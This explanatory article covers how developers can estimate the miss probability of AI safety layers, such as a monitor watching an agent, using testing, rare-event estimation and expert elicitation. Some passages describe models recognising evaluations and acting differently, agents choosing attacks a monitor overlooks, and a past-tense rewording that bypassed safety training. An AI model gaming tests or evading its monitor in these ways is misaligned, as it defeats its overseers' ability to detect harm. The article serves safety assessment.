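# Estimating Whether an AI Safety Measure Works When It Cannot Be Tested: Expert Elicitation and Small Probabilities

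## What does it mean to estimate whether an AI safety layer works?

A safety layer is a single measure meant to prevent or catch an event in which an advanced AI system could do serious damage. For example, a company may run a model in a sealed computing environment with no internet access, or have a second program watch what the model does and raise an alarm. Developers stack several layers because they expect each one to have flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this defence-in-depth and compares it to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together cut infections a good deal although none of them works every time.

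Whoever decides whether to deploy an AI system needs to know how often its safety layers fail. Some developers now tie that decision to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case that relies on a layer needs an estimate of its failure rate. For many layers, no experiment supplies that estimate, because the situation that matters has never occurred and nobody wants it to occur. The estimate then has to come from experts who know the system, through elicitation, a planned procedure for obtaining probabilities or ranges from them.

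Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts from AI safety, cybersecurity and neighbouring fields. They think expert elicitation is increasingly used partly to make up for evaluations that do not measure what a risk estimate needs, and warn that relying heavily on it shifts the burden of uncertainty onto subjective judgment.

### Four quantities that people confuse

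Suppose, with invented figures, that a house catches fire once in two hundred years and that its smoke alarm stays silent at one fire in ten. The chance of a fire without an alarm is then about one in two thousand per year. Move the same alarm to a restaurant kitchen that has a fire every other year, and the yearly figure becomes one in twenty. The alarm is exactly as good as before. So "how safe is this alarm?" has at least two answers, and for AI systems it helps to keep four quantities apart:

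- The chance of an attempt: how likely it is that the system tries something seriously harmful within a stated period.
- The miss probability: how likely the safety layer is to fail on an occasion when someone needs it.
- The yearly chance of harm, which depends on both the chance of an attempt and the miss probability.
- Confidence in the argument: how far anyone should trust the reasoning behind any of these numbers.

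If *n* attempts occur in a year and the layer misses each one independently with probability *m*, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ, which is close to *n* × *m* when that product is small. Independence is doubtful for AI, because an agent that has found one gap can use it again. Engineers have long kept the chance of failure on each occasion separate from the chance of failure over a whole period. Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, distinguish a "probability of failure on demand" from a failure rate over time and from total exposure. In the house example, the fire is the demand.

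Confidence in the argument is the hardest of the four to interpret, because it is often a probability about a probability. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a weather forecaster who predicts sun. Past records show that such predictions fail one time in twenty, so the forecaster can add "and I am 95% confident in the forecast". The 95% describes the forecasting process. Similarly, a developer can claim with modest confidence that a system poses no cyber risk at all, or with more confidence that the risk stays below a stated figure. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a method of building such arguments, also distinguishes claims that contain a numerical estimate from absolute claims whose confidence is a separate subjective probability.

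When the estimated probability is tiny, confidence in the argument can matter more than the estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument about it:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Ord and his co-authors give the example of a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. They argue that this extra uncertainty is more likely to raise the estimate than lower it, because practically any alternative value is higher than one in a billion.

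For AI safety layers, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flawed argument looks optimistic. Suppose a layer's miss probability is one in a thousand if the argument for that figure is sound, and one in two if it is flawed. If the argument has a one-in-ten chance of being flawed, the overall miss probability is about 5%, nearly all of it from the chance that the argument is flawed.

### Why nobody can stage the decisive occasion

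Engineers can test a monitoring program by scripting harmful actions, feeding them in and counting the misses. A long run without a miss puts some upper limit on the probability of a miss, but it is hard to know how closely the scripted actions resemble a real one that the program would have to catch.

If an event has never happened, there are no past cases to count, and a full-strength test of the safety layer could cause the damage the layer is meant to prevent. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can validate a risk model without outcomes to check it against, yet the model is meant to help avoid those outcomes.

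That leaves imitations, which AI systems can often recognise. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript receives a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models reached between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each closed-source family the newest release did best. These results show how well models can recognise a test when asked. The evidence is patchier on whether they consider whether they are being tested without being prompted, and behave differently as a result.

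Some of that evidence comes from *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that runs from chat to the control of simulated robots. When the written reasoning of the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash showed suspicion of a test, 24% of its episodes were unsafe, compared with 39% otherwise. The other two open-weight models in the study differed in the same direction. But the suspicion was not randomly assigned, and an obvious hazard may both make a scene look more like a test and make the model more cautious. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated evaluation where the correct behaviour might be to refuse, but it still went ahead with the hazardous pour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure. Awareness of a test could also make a model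 look less safe than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model might misbehave in a test because it sees that nothing there has consequences.

Selection would still be a problem even if a model never recognised a test. Testers choose the scripted attempts, but an agent working against its monitor chooses its own and has every reason to choose ones the monitor overlooks. A monitor that catches 99 of 100 kinds of sabotage has a miss probability close to 1 against an agent that has found the hundredth. Even a small change can get past a safeguard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which rewriting a harmful request in the past tense got it past a model's safety training. The report also cautions that risks are not necessarily low when testers find none.

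Models also change, and tests run last spring covered only the agent that existed then. Jackson and colleagues list rapid growth in capability among the features that set AI apart from older safety-critical industries, because an improvement can suddenly shift the probabilities that an earlier assessment relied on. Using a measured miss rate for the next version requires an argument that the rate still applies, and somebody has to judge how good that argument is.

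### An invented monitor and a precise question

Consider an invented company that lets an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on its own, write and run code on the company's internal systems. A second model, the monitor, reads the agent's actions and can flag any of them to a person on duty. The company has a target question, meaning a question whose answer it wants and does not know:

> If the agent takes a seriously harmful action in the next year, how likely is the monitor to fail to flag it before harm is done?

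The answer is a miss probability. "Given that" means the estimate excludes how likely an attempt is, so even an expert who trusts the agent completely has to imagine that the trust was misplaced. If the agent does turn harmful, the company's earlier checks have probably failed somewhere, and the expert should judge the monitor with that in mind. "Before harm is done" means that a late flag counts as a miss. "In the next year" includes whatever versions of the agent and the monitor the company is running by then. "Seriously harmful" still needs a written threshold, such as destroying the company's backups.

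The question "does the monitor work?" is vague enough that experts who agree about the risks can give different answers. Suppose two experts both think there is a 1% chance that the agent tries something seriously harmful this year, and a 50% chance that the monitor would miss it. One takes the question to be about catching the agent and answers 50%. The other takes it to be about getting through the year without an unflagged disaster and answers 99.5%. Their average, about 75%, answers neither question. A third expert might report the share of scripted attacks that the monitor caught last month. The vagueness can also hide a real disagreement, if two people who mean different things happen to give the same number.

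### What a probability means when there is nothing to count

The monitor question concerns one company in one year, with no long series of similar years from which to take a frequency, so the probability here is a degree of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* traces this idea from the mathematician Augustus De Morgan in 1847 to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the twentieth century, and gives the usual precise definition. A person's degree of belief in an event is *p* if *p* is the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For the monitor, both sides would call off the bet and return the stakes if the agent never took a harmful action.

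Someone whose betting prices break the rules of probability can be led into a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. This is the standard argument for keeping beliefs coherent. Real bets are still a poor way to measure beliefs about catastrophe, because the winner may be unable to collect. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended. It is therefore safer to ask experts what price they consider fair, without having them bet. Coherence also does not guarantee accuracy, since perfectly coherent beliefs can be absurd.

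Experts often give a range, most simply as three numbers. For example, an expert asked how many days it will rain in a certain city next year might answer 90, 120 and 160. This means the expert sees a 5% chance that the true number is below 90, a 50% chance that it is below 120, and a 5% chance that it is above 160. Analysts call these numbers the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles.

To give a range for a miss probability, an expert imagines a long run of occasions like the one in question and estimates a range for the fraction that the layer would miss. The expert's single probability for the next occasion is the mean of the possible fractions, weighted by how likely the expert thinks each one is. This mean can be well above the median. An expert who thinks a layer is equally likely to miss 2% or 40% of attempts should give 21% as the probability that it misses the next one.

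### Calibration, narrowness and scores

An expert is well calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events occur, so about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance should happen. For three-number ranges, about one true value in twenty should fall below the low number and one in twenty above the high one. A useful expert also gives narrow ranges, because calibration alone doesn't require much knowledge. An expert who gives every city in a country the same wide range for rainy days, taken from the national spread, can be perfectly calibrated while knowing nothing about any particular city.

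The two aims can conflict, and calibration should not always take priority. Suppose five of ten events happen. Anna gives all ten a 50% chance and is perfectly calibrated. Ben gives 60% to the five that happen and 40% to the five that do not. Ben is poorly calibrated, since everything he rated at 60% happened, yet he was closer to the truth than Anna on every event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* credits the philosopher James Joyce with this kind of objection to calibration as a measure of belief.

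A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number that measures how good the forecast was. Forecasts about the monitor are hard to score because the agent may never take a harmful action, which could leave the target question unanswered. Analysts can instead score experts on seed questions, whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn but the experts don't know. The obvious score, the distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), rewards experts for misstating their beliefs. An expert who believes the chance is 30% gets the best expected score by saying 0%. This would make the score useless for small probabilities, because every expert would have a reason to report zero.

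A proper scoring rule removes the incentive, since an expert gets the best expected score by reporting their true belief. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the first to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 was looking for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. They treat scores as penalties, so lower is better; other writers flip the sign. With *p* for the stated probability and *y* for the outcome, the two most popular rules for yes-or-no events are:

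- Brier score: (*p* − *y*)²
- Logarithmic score: −log *p* if the event happens, −log(1 − *p*) if it does not

An expert minimizes their expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. If they believe *q* and report *p*, their expected penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which equals (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when *p* equals *q*. In the example above, Anna's average Brier score is 0.25 and Ben's is 0.16, so Ben scores better despite worse calibration.

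Some proper scoring rules are too coarse for rare events. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the example of a score that depends only on whether the forecast fell on the right side of 50%. Forecasters can't expect to do better under that rule by misreporting their beliefs, but forecasts of one in ten and one in a million receive the same score.

The Brier and logarithmic scores also differ in how they penalize errors about small probabilities. Suppose the true chance of a miss is 1 in 100 and an expert says 1 in 1,000. The expected Brier penalty for the error is 0.009², the same as for saying 50.9% when the true chance is 50%. Under the logarithmic score, the expected penalty for the tenfold understatement is more than eighty times larger than for the error around 50%, which is much closer to how a safety engineer would see it. But *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical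 Prediction Training* (2018) notes that a forecaster who is totally certain and wrong receives an infinite logarithmic penalty. If an expert even once declares that a layer cannot fail and it then fails, their score can never recover.

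## How much can testing alone show?

Suppose the engineers at the invented company stage 300 harmful actions, and the monitor flags every one. If its true miss probability is *m* and the actions are independent, the chance of flagging all 300 is (1 − *m*)³⁰⁰. A monitor that misses one action in ten has practically no chance of doing this, one that misses one in a hundred has about a 5% chance, and one that misses one in a thousand has a 74% chance. A perfect result is therefore good evidence that the monitor isn't bad, but it does little to show whether the monitor misses one action in a thousand or far fewer.

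To get an upper limit on *m* from *n* clean cases, statisticians look for the value that would have made the clean run a 5% event:

(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the limit is about 3/*n*, or about 1% for 300 cases. To lower it to 1 in 10,000, the engineers would need about 30,000 cases without a miss. If the monitor had missed one of the 300, the limit would be 1.6%, and they would need about 470 cases in total, with no further miss, to get back to 1%.

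### The prior doesn't wash out

The 5% in this calculation means that a monitor with a miss probability above 1% would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 300 cases. Concluding that there is a 95% probability that this monitor's miss probability is below 1% would also require a prior, a probability distribution over *m* that describes what someone believed before the tests.

The prior is usually a beta distribution, because the update is simple. Beta(*a*, *b*) has mean *a*/(*a* + *b*), and *n* passes turn it into Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*). The uniform prior, which treats every value of *m* as equally likely, is Beta(1, 1). After 300 passes its mean is 1/302, or 0.33%. Beta(0.5, 0.5) puts more weight on values close to 0 and 1, and its mean after 300 passes is 0.17%.

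Statisticians use both priors to express near-ignorance, yet one answer is twice the other. Even after 30,000 passes, the means are 0.0033% and 0.0017%, still a factor of two apart. A miss would bring them proportionally closer (with one miss in 300 cases, the means are 0.66% and 0.50%), but the most reassuring test results have no misses. For those results, the answer still depends on how much weight the prior gives to very small values of *m*, and the tests provide almost no information about that.

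Experts usually know something about a system, but rarely enough to specify a full prior distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the miss probability is at most 1 in 10,000". Of all the priors that fit this statement, the analyst uses the one that gives the highest chance of a miss after the tests. For 300 passes, that prior puts the remaining 10% of belief on a miss probability of about 0.36%. This is high enough to affect the result, yet a system with that miss probability would still pass all 300 tests about a third of the time. The resulting chance of a miss on the next occasion is 0.023%. If the expert is only 50% confident, it is 0.10%, more than four times as high. The method protects the analyst from the parts of the prior that the expert left unstated, but the result still depends on the expert's judgment of the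 90%.

### What software engineers found

Engineers who certify critical software faced this problem decades ago. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite a requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour for civil aircraft, and one of 10⁻¹² failures per hour for a processor in urban trains. The aircraft requirement is less extreme than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just meets it still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

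Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission. A system that reliable runs for about 10¹⁰ hours, on average, before it fails, so engineers testing a single copy should expect to wait 1.14 million years to see one failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten.

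Testing gives diminishing returns even when engineers fix each fault they find and extrapolate the improvement. Littlewood and Strigini give the test record of a command and control system for which engineers did this. By the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the program's estimated mean time to failure. By the 130th it was 70 times, so each improvement took proportionally more testing than the last. They explain that the faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain cause failures only rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to another program's first six bug fixes and projected it to the aircraft-style target. By that projection, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

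A fix also invalidates some of the evidence already collected. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault and make the program worse by any amount. They see no way to become confident in the repair except to run the program for a long time without a failure. The problem is probably worse for a company that retrains its monitor after a miss, because retraining can change the monitor's behavior on any input, including those it handled correctly in earlier tests.

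According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest safety level, but also acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

The monitor is easier to test in one respect, because the company cares about misses per attempt, attempts should be rare, and replaying one takes seconds. Butler and Finelli found that the testing time required depends heavily on how often a system receives inputs. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs per second needs more than a million years of testing to meet their target, while one that receives an input per month needs 16 days. This exception was of little use to them, since flight-control software never receives inputs that rarely. But an AI company can have a language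 model write staged attempts, which makes 30,000 cases feasible, so the number of cases is not what stops testing from answering the target question.

### The cases have to resemble the real thing

The formula (1 − *m*)ⁿ applies only if each case is an independent draw from the same population as the real occasion. Suppose the engineers wrote ten scripts and varied the file names and wording to get 300 cases. If the monitor catches either every version of a script or none, the 300 cases count as only ten draws, and the upper limit is 26% instead of 1%.

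Independent scripts would still sample only what the testers thought of. Littlewood and Strigini insist that test cases be statistically representative of real use. They note that the same operating system's reliability differs greatly between sites, and that nobody knew how to apply a figure measured in one environment to another. The environments in their examples at least do not react to the tests, unlike an AI agent that wants to do harm.

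A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let *s* be the chance that a real attempt resembles the staged ones:

*m* = *s* × *m*(staged) + (1 − *s*) × *m*(other)

Suppose, for illustration, that *s* is 80% and the monitor misses half of all other attempts. If its miss probability on staged attempts is 1%, the overall figure is 10.8%. If the engineers run 30,000 cases and get the staged figure down to 0.01%, the overall figure falls to 10.0%, a drop of less than one percentage point for a hundred times as much testing. An agent that chooses attempts that are likely to get past the monitor also makes *s* smaller.

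An agent that recognizes a test might also misbehave clumsily in it, which would make the monitor look good. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) write in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that watching a model's outputs in the lab is unlikely to provide certainty about its behavior elsewhere. Developers fit these systems to data instead of designing their parts, so they have no blueprint from which to argue that a system will behave the same way in deployment as in the lab.

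### Measuring probabilities too small to sample

A test that records only pass or fail gives very little information. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may comply on the thousandth try. If researchers could directly measure the small probability that the model complies, they could learn something even from tests in which nothing went wrong.

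In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied an early version of this problem using three very small language models. They fed the models random inputs of eight kinds, such as strings of Python code or Spanish words, and asked how often a particular token (a word or piece of a word) would be the model's top choice. They chose tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, measured by running about four billion random inputs. Each estimation method got only about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once in ordinary sampling.

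One family of methods, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distorted distribution in which the rare output is common, then corrects for the distortion. An input that is 1,000 times as likely under the distorted distribution as under the real one counts for a thousandth as much. The other family, activation extrapolation, does not require the rare output to occur in the sample. One such method, quadratic logit decomposition, records the model's internal state on *n* ordinary inputs and splits each state into two uncorrelated parts. It then recombines the parts of different inputs into *n*² artificial states and counts how many would produce the rare output.

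Both families beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because importance sampling only works if the search finds an input that triggers the behavior. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. A model that misbehaves only when it detects with high confidence that it is not being tested might be similar. Wu and Hilton suggest applying low-probability estimation to a range of inputs wide enough to include any the model could receive in deployment. Their experiments covered only single tokens, and no one has shown that this works for a realistic model.

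Wu and Hilton's ranking also depended on adjusting each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. They made this correction because methods often returned zero, for which the scoring rule was undefined. Outside an experiment, nobody knows the true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) reran the benchmark with a scoring rule that can handle zeros, and scored the raw estimates. Without the correction, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but guessed too high, most of all for the rarest tokens.

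Parulekar and Liu added their own method based on splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be broken into six successive steps that each succeed one time in ten. The method's estimates were less biased but varied more from token to token. It performed best or tied for best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but did worse than quadratic logit decomposition when underestimates counted much more. Penalizing underestimates more seems closer to what matters for a safety layer, so quadratic logit decomposition may be the better method to use despite being less accurate.

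### From single tokens to harmful answers

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied full answers from ordinary chat models. They first showed that checking a single answer to each request can miss harmful behavior. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak (a trick prompt meant to defeat safety training). The model complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next word. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

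Researchers built an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations away from refusal, so that they didn't have to draw 10,000 answers each time. They sampled answers from this version and reweighted them to estimate probabilities for the original model. On several benchmarks, this matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴ from 500 answers.

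Angell and colleagues then had another model write 25 paraphrases of each request, none meant to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the model Phi-4 had an estimated 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ chance of giving a harmful answer. For the worst paraphrase of that request, the estimate was 19%, about 200,000 times higher. The smallest estimates are somewhat doubtful, since 10,000 brute-force samples cannot confirm a probability near one in a million, but the jump is far too large to be noise. Angell and colleagues conclude that an estimate for one query is a poor guide to how the model behaves in deployment.

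Single runs can mislead too. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, generate many answers in parallel, stopping at intervals to copy the partial answers that seem likely to become harmful and drop some of the others. They weight the answers so that the estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many runs. For one story prompt, a reference run of about a million samples gave a rough estimate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ for the chance of a toxic continuation, based on only 13 toxic stories. One version of the method averaged 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ over 40 runs, but the spread between runs was 2.07 × 10⁻⁵, larger than the estimate itself. When Liu and colleagues grouped the partial answers at random, the method was still unbiased in theory, but 91% of the runs returned zero, so a company that ran it once would most likely have concluded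 that there was no problem.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which offers a general framework for such work, describes the field as still in its infancy.

### Extrapolating to queries nobody has tried

A developer also wants to know about queries that nobody has sent yet. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast how likely the worst of these queries are to produce an unwanted behavior. They measured this probability for each query in a test set, then looked at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries.

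The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as the highest flood in a century. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*). If the tail has a common shape called Gumbel, the score of the worst query in *n* rises in a straight line with log *n*. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger *n*.

This means that −log *p* shrinks by the same factor for every tenfold increase in queries. Suppose, with invented figures, that it is 20 for the worst query in a hundred (a probability of about 2 in a billion) and 10 for the worst in a thousand (about 5 in 100,000). The line then predicts 5 for the worst in 10,000 (about 0.7%) and 2.5 for the worst in 100,000 (about 8%). A developer who had tested a thousand queries would have seen nothing alarming, even though the forecast for a modest deployment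 is bad.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst query's probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. To save computation, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence in most of these experiments. A smaller experiment with sampled answers also gave fairly accurate forecasts.

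For a safety layer, the limits of the method matter more than its average error. The forecasts extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, while Jones and colleagues note that deployed models process billions of queries a day. Forecasting from a thousand queries to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, and it works only if a line fitted to ten points stays straight over that whole range. The test and deployment queries also came from the same source, and the simulated attackers did not adapt. Angell and colleagues got good predictions from a related method, but they randomly split a pool of paraphrases into test and deployment queries, so almost every "unseen" query probably had very similar queries in the test set.

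The invented company could use the same idea. If the monitor gives each action a suspicion score and flags everything above 50, the engineers can look at the scores of the 300 staged actions as well as the flags. A lowest score of 95 is more reassuring than a lowest score of 52, although the monitor catches every action in both cases. By extrapolating from the lowest scores, the engineers could estimate how often the monitor would miss an action of the staged kind, and the estimate might be well below the 1% limit. But this only improves the estimate of *m*(staged), and nearly all of the risk in the earlier arithmetic came from the other term.

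### What is left to judgment

Tests alone can't establish *s*, the chance that a real attempt would resemble the staged ones, or *m*(other), the chance that the monitor would miss an attempt that didn't. More staged cases would not help estimate either, but a different kind of test might. The company could pay outsiders to attack the monitor without telling them what the engineers had tried, and count how many of their successful attacks were of a new kind. Someone would still have to judge how an agent with more time, or more knowledge of the company's systems, compares with those outsiders.

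That judgment also has to account for failures nobody has imagined. Classical risk assessment, as nuclear engineers practice it, starts from a list of ways the system can fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that this approach fits AI poorly because AI systems work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. An expert who thinks a list of staged attacks is 80% complete is also estimating how much is missing from it.

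## What goes wrong when people judge rare events?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how people judge rare events, mostly with questions whose answers the researchers could look up, such as how many Americans die of botulism in a year. People's answers are often wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, and many of the errors come from how the researchers asked the question. Although nobody can look up how often the invented company's monitor would miss a real attempt, there is little reason to think that people avoid these errors when the questions are about AI.

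### The answer depends on the format

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside the existential-risk tournament described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The median graduate gave a 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten events with known probabilities, including death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to estimate the risk of AI extinction as "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower, although the reference events contained no information about AI.

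The format and the reference events changed together, so we can't tell from the survey which change mattered. The reference events probably had some effect. In an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, said that when his team removed the reference events with the lowest probabilities, several people chose the lowest number left on the list. They may have meant only that the event they were judging was as unlikely as anything listed.

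The percentages people give are also suspect. Karger recalled a podcast on which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI but put the chance of extinction at "maybe like 15%" when the host asked whether she meant there was none.

At the time of the interview, the institute had not tried the second format on experts or on superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Someone who already has a considered estimate may be less affected by the format. But even a shift a thousand times smaller than the public's would change an estimate by a factor of 600, enough to turn a miss probability of 1% into 1 in 60,000.

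Persoskie and Downs come closer to separating the effects of answer format and reference events in *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015). A risk ladder is a list of familiar risks in order of likelihood. In three experiments, people estimated the chances of rare hazards in different formats, such as "1 in X" and "X in 100,000". The format strongly affected the size of the estimates, and showing people a ladder or a few comparison risks did not reduce this effect. The comparisons did tend to reduce gross overestimates of rare events, but they changed estimates of common events less.

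Reference events can also raise an estimate. Karger asked his interviewer for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting, and the interviewer first guessed below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, he or she raised the guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the recorded figure of around 1 in 50,000. Karger added that nobody knew whether reference events help on average.

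The effect is not limited to tiny probabilities. An older experiment tested conditional judgments, which have the same form as a miss probability. Researchers asked 158 people how lethal 20 conditions are for those who have them. Each person answered one of four mathematically equivalent versions of the question, and the researchers converted every answer into deaths per 100,000 cases:

| What people estimated | Influenza | Heart attack |
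|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 100,000 cases | 393 | 13,011 |
| Number of deaths, given the number of cases | 6 | 3,666 |
| Number of survivors, given the number of deaths | 511 | 27,477 |
| Survivors for each death | 26 | 131 |
| True figure | 6 | 16,250 |

The highest answer for heart attacks is about 210 times the lowest. People asked how many survive for each death typically said about 760, when the true number was about five. The company may likewise get a much more reassuring answer by asking its experts how many harmful actions the monitor catches for each one it misses than by asking how many it misses out of 1,000.

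The four groups agreed much more about which conditions were deadlier, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.83. So an expert who thinks the monitor is worse at detecting data theft than backup deletion may be right about the order even if both percentage estimates are far off.

### Scales for small numbers

People handle small probabilities badly when they are written as "1 in X". According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), readers sometimes take 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. Odds also caused trouble in an experiment that Wright, Bolger and Rowe recount in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*. Of the 36 students who forecast events such as a fall in the pound, 29 were better calibrated when they answered in probabilities than in odds.

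An ordinary line from 0 to 100% has the opposite problem, because everything below 1% has to fit in the first hundredth of the line. Another group of researchers drew a magnifying glass over that part and showed it on a logarithmic scale, where each step is a factor of ten. They tested this on 207 people, including veterans and university staff. The median estimate of the chance of becoming a parent of sextuplets was 1 in 100,000 with the magnifying glass and 1 in 100 without it. Estimates for common events, such as catching a cold in the next year, did not change.

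The "1 in X" format did worst of the four compared. People found it harder to use, gave less stable answers two weeks later, and contradicted their own ranking of the events more often. These tests measured consistency, so they do not show that answers on the magnified scale were accurate. Still, 1 in 100 is an absurdly high estimate for sextuplets, and an engineer who believes that the monitor misses one action in 50,000 cannot mark that rate on an ordinary line.

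Specialists have similar trouble. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes cancer doctors who had to supply thousands of probabilities for a model of a rare tumor. When they marked several probabilities on one line, they tended to space the marks to look attractive. They found it almost impossible to picture a hundred patients with a particular combination of features, because they had seen so few. The analysts also tried lotteries, in which the expert compares a bet on the medical event with a bet at known odds, but the doctors found many of the situations too rare or too unethical to imagine. Engineers will probably find it no easier to picture a hundred occasions on which their own agent attacks the company.

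The easiest precaution is to ask for the same probability in two formats. If an engineer gives 1% on a line but 1 in 20,000 in words, neither number is a settled belief, and the company can ask the engineer to reconcile them.

### Memorable causes and flattened scales

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people to estimate how many Americans die each year from each of 40 causes. As a starting point, the researchers told one group that motor vehicle accidents kill 50,000 people a year, and the other that electrocution kills 1,000.

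Both groups overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. Botulism killed about two people a year, but the motor vehicle group's typical estimate was 379. Heart disease killed 738,000, and that group's typical estimate was 25,900. People who had heard the larger number as a starting point gave higher estimates for most causes. The electrocution group's typical estimate for botulism, for example, was 88. An expert who has just read that the monitor's upper limit from testing is 1% may similarly give an estimate too close to 1%.

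Random error may cause some of this flattening. If an engineer's true belief is 0.1% and their answers vary by about a percentage point, the answers can rise to 1% but can't fall below zero, so the average is too high. Wright and colleagues note that random error can explain much but not all of the miscalibration in such studies.

Other errors depended on the cause of death. Diabetes killed about twice as many people as homicide, yet both groups thought homicide killed more than three times as many as diabetes. Lichtenstein and colleagues counted 278 reports of homicides in a local newspaper and none of deaths from diabetes. People also overestimated deaths from tornadoes, floods and accidents by more than the general flattening explains, and underestimated deaths from asthma and tuberculosis. Warning people about these biases did not help them correct their answers.

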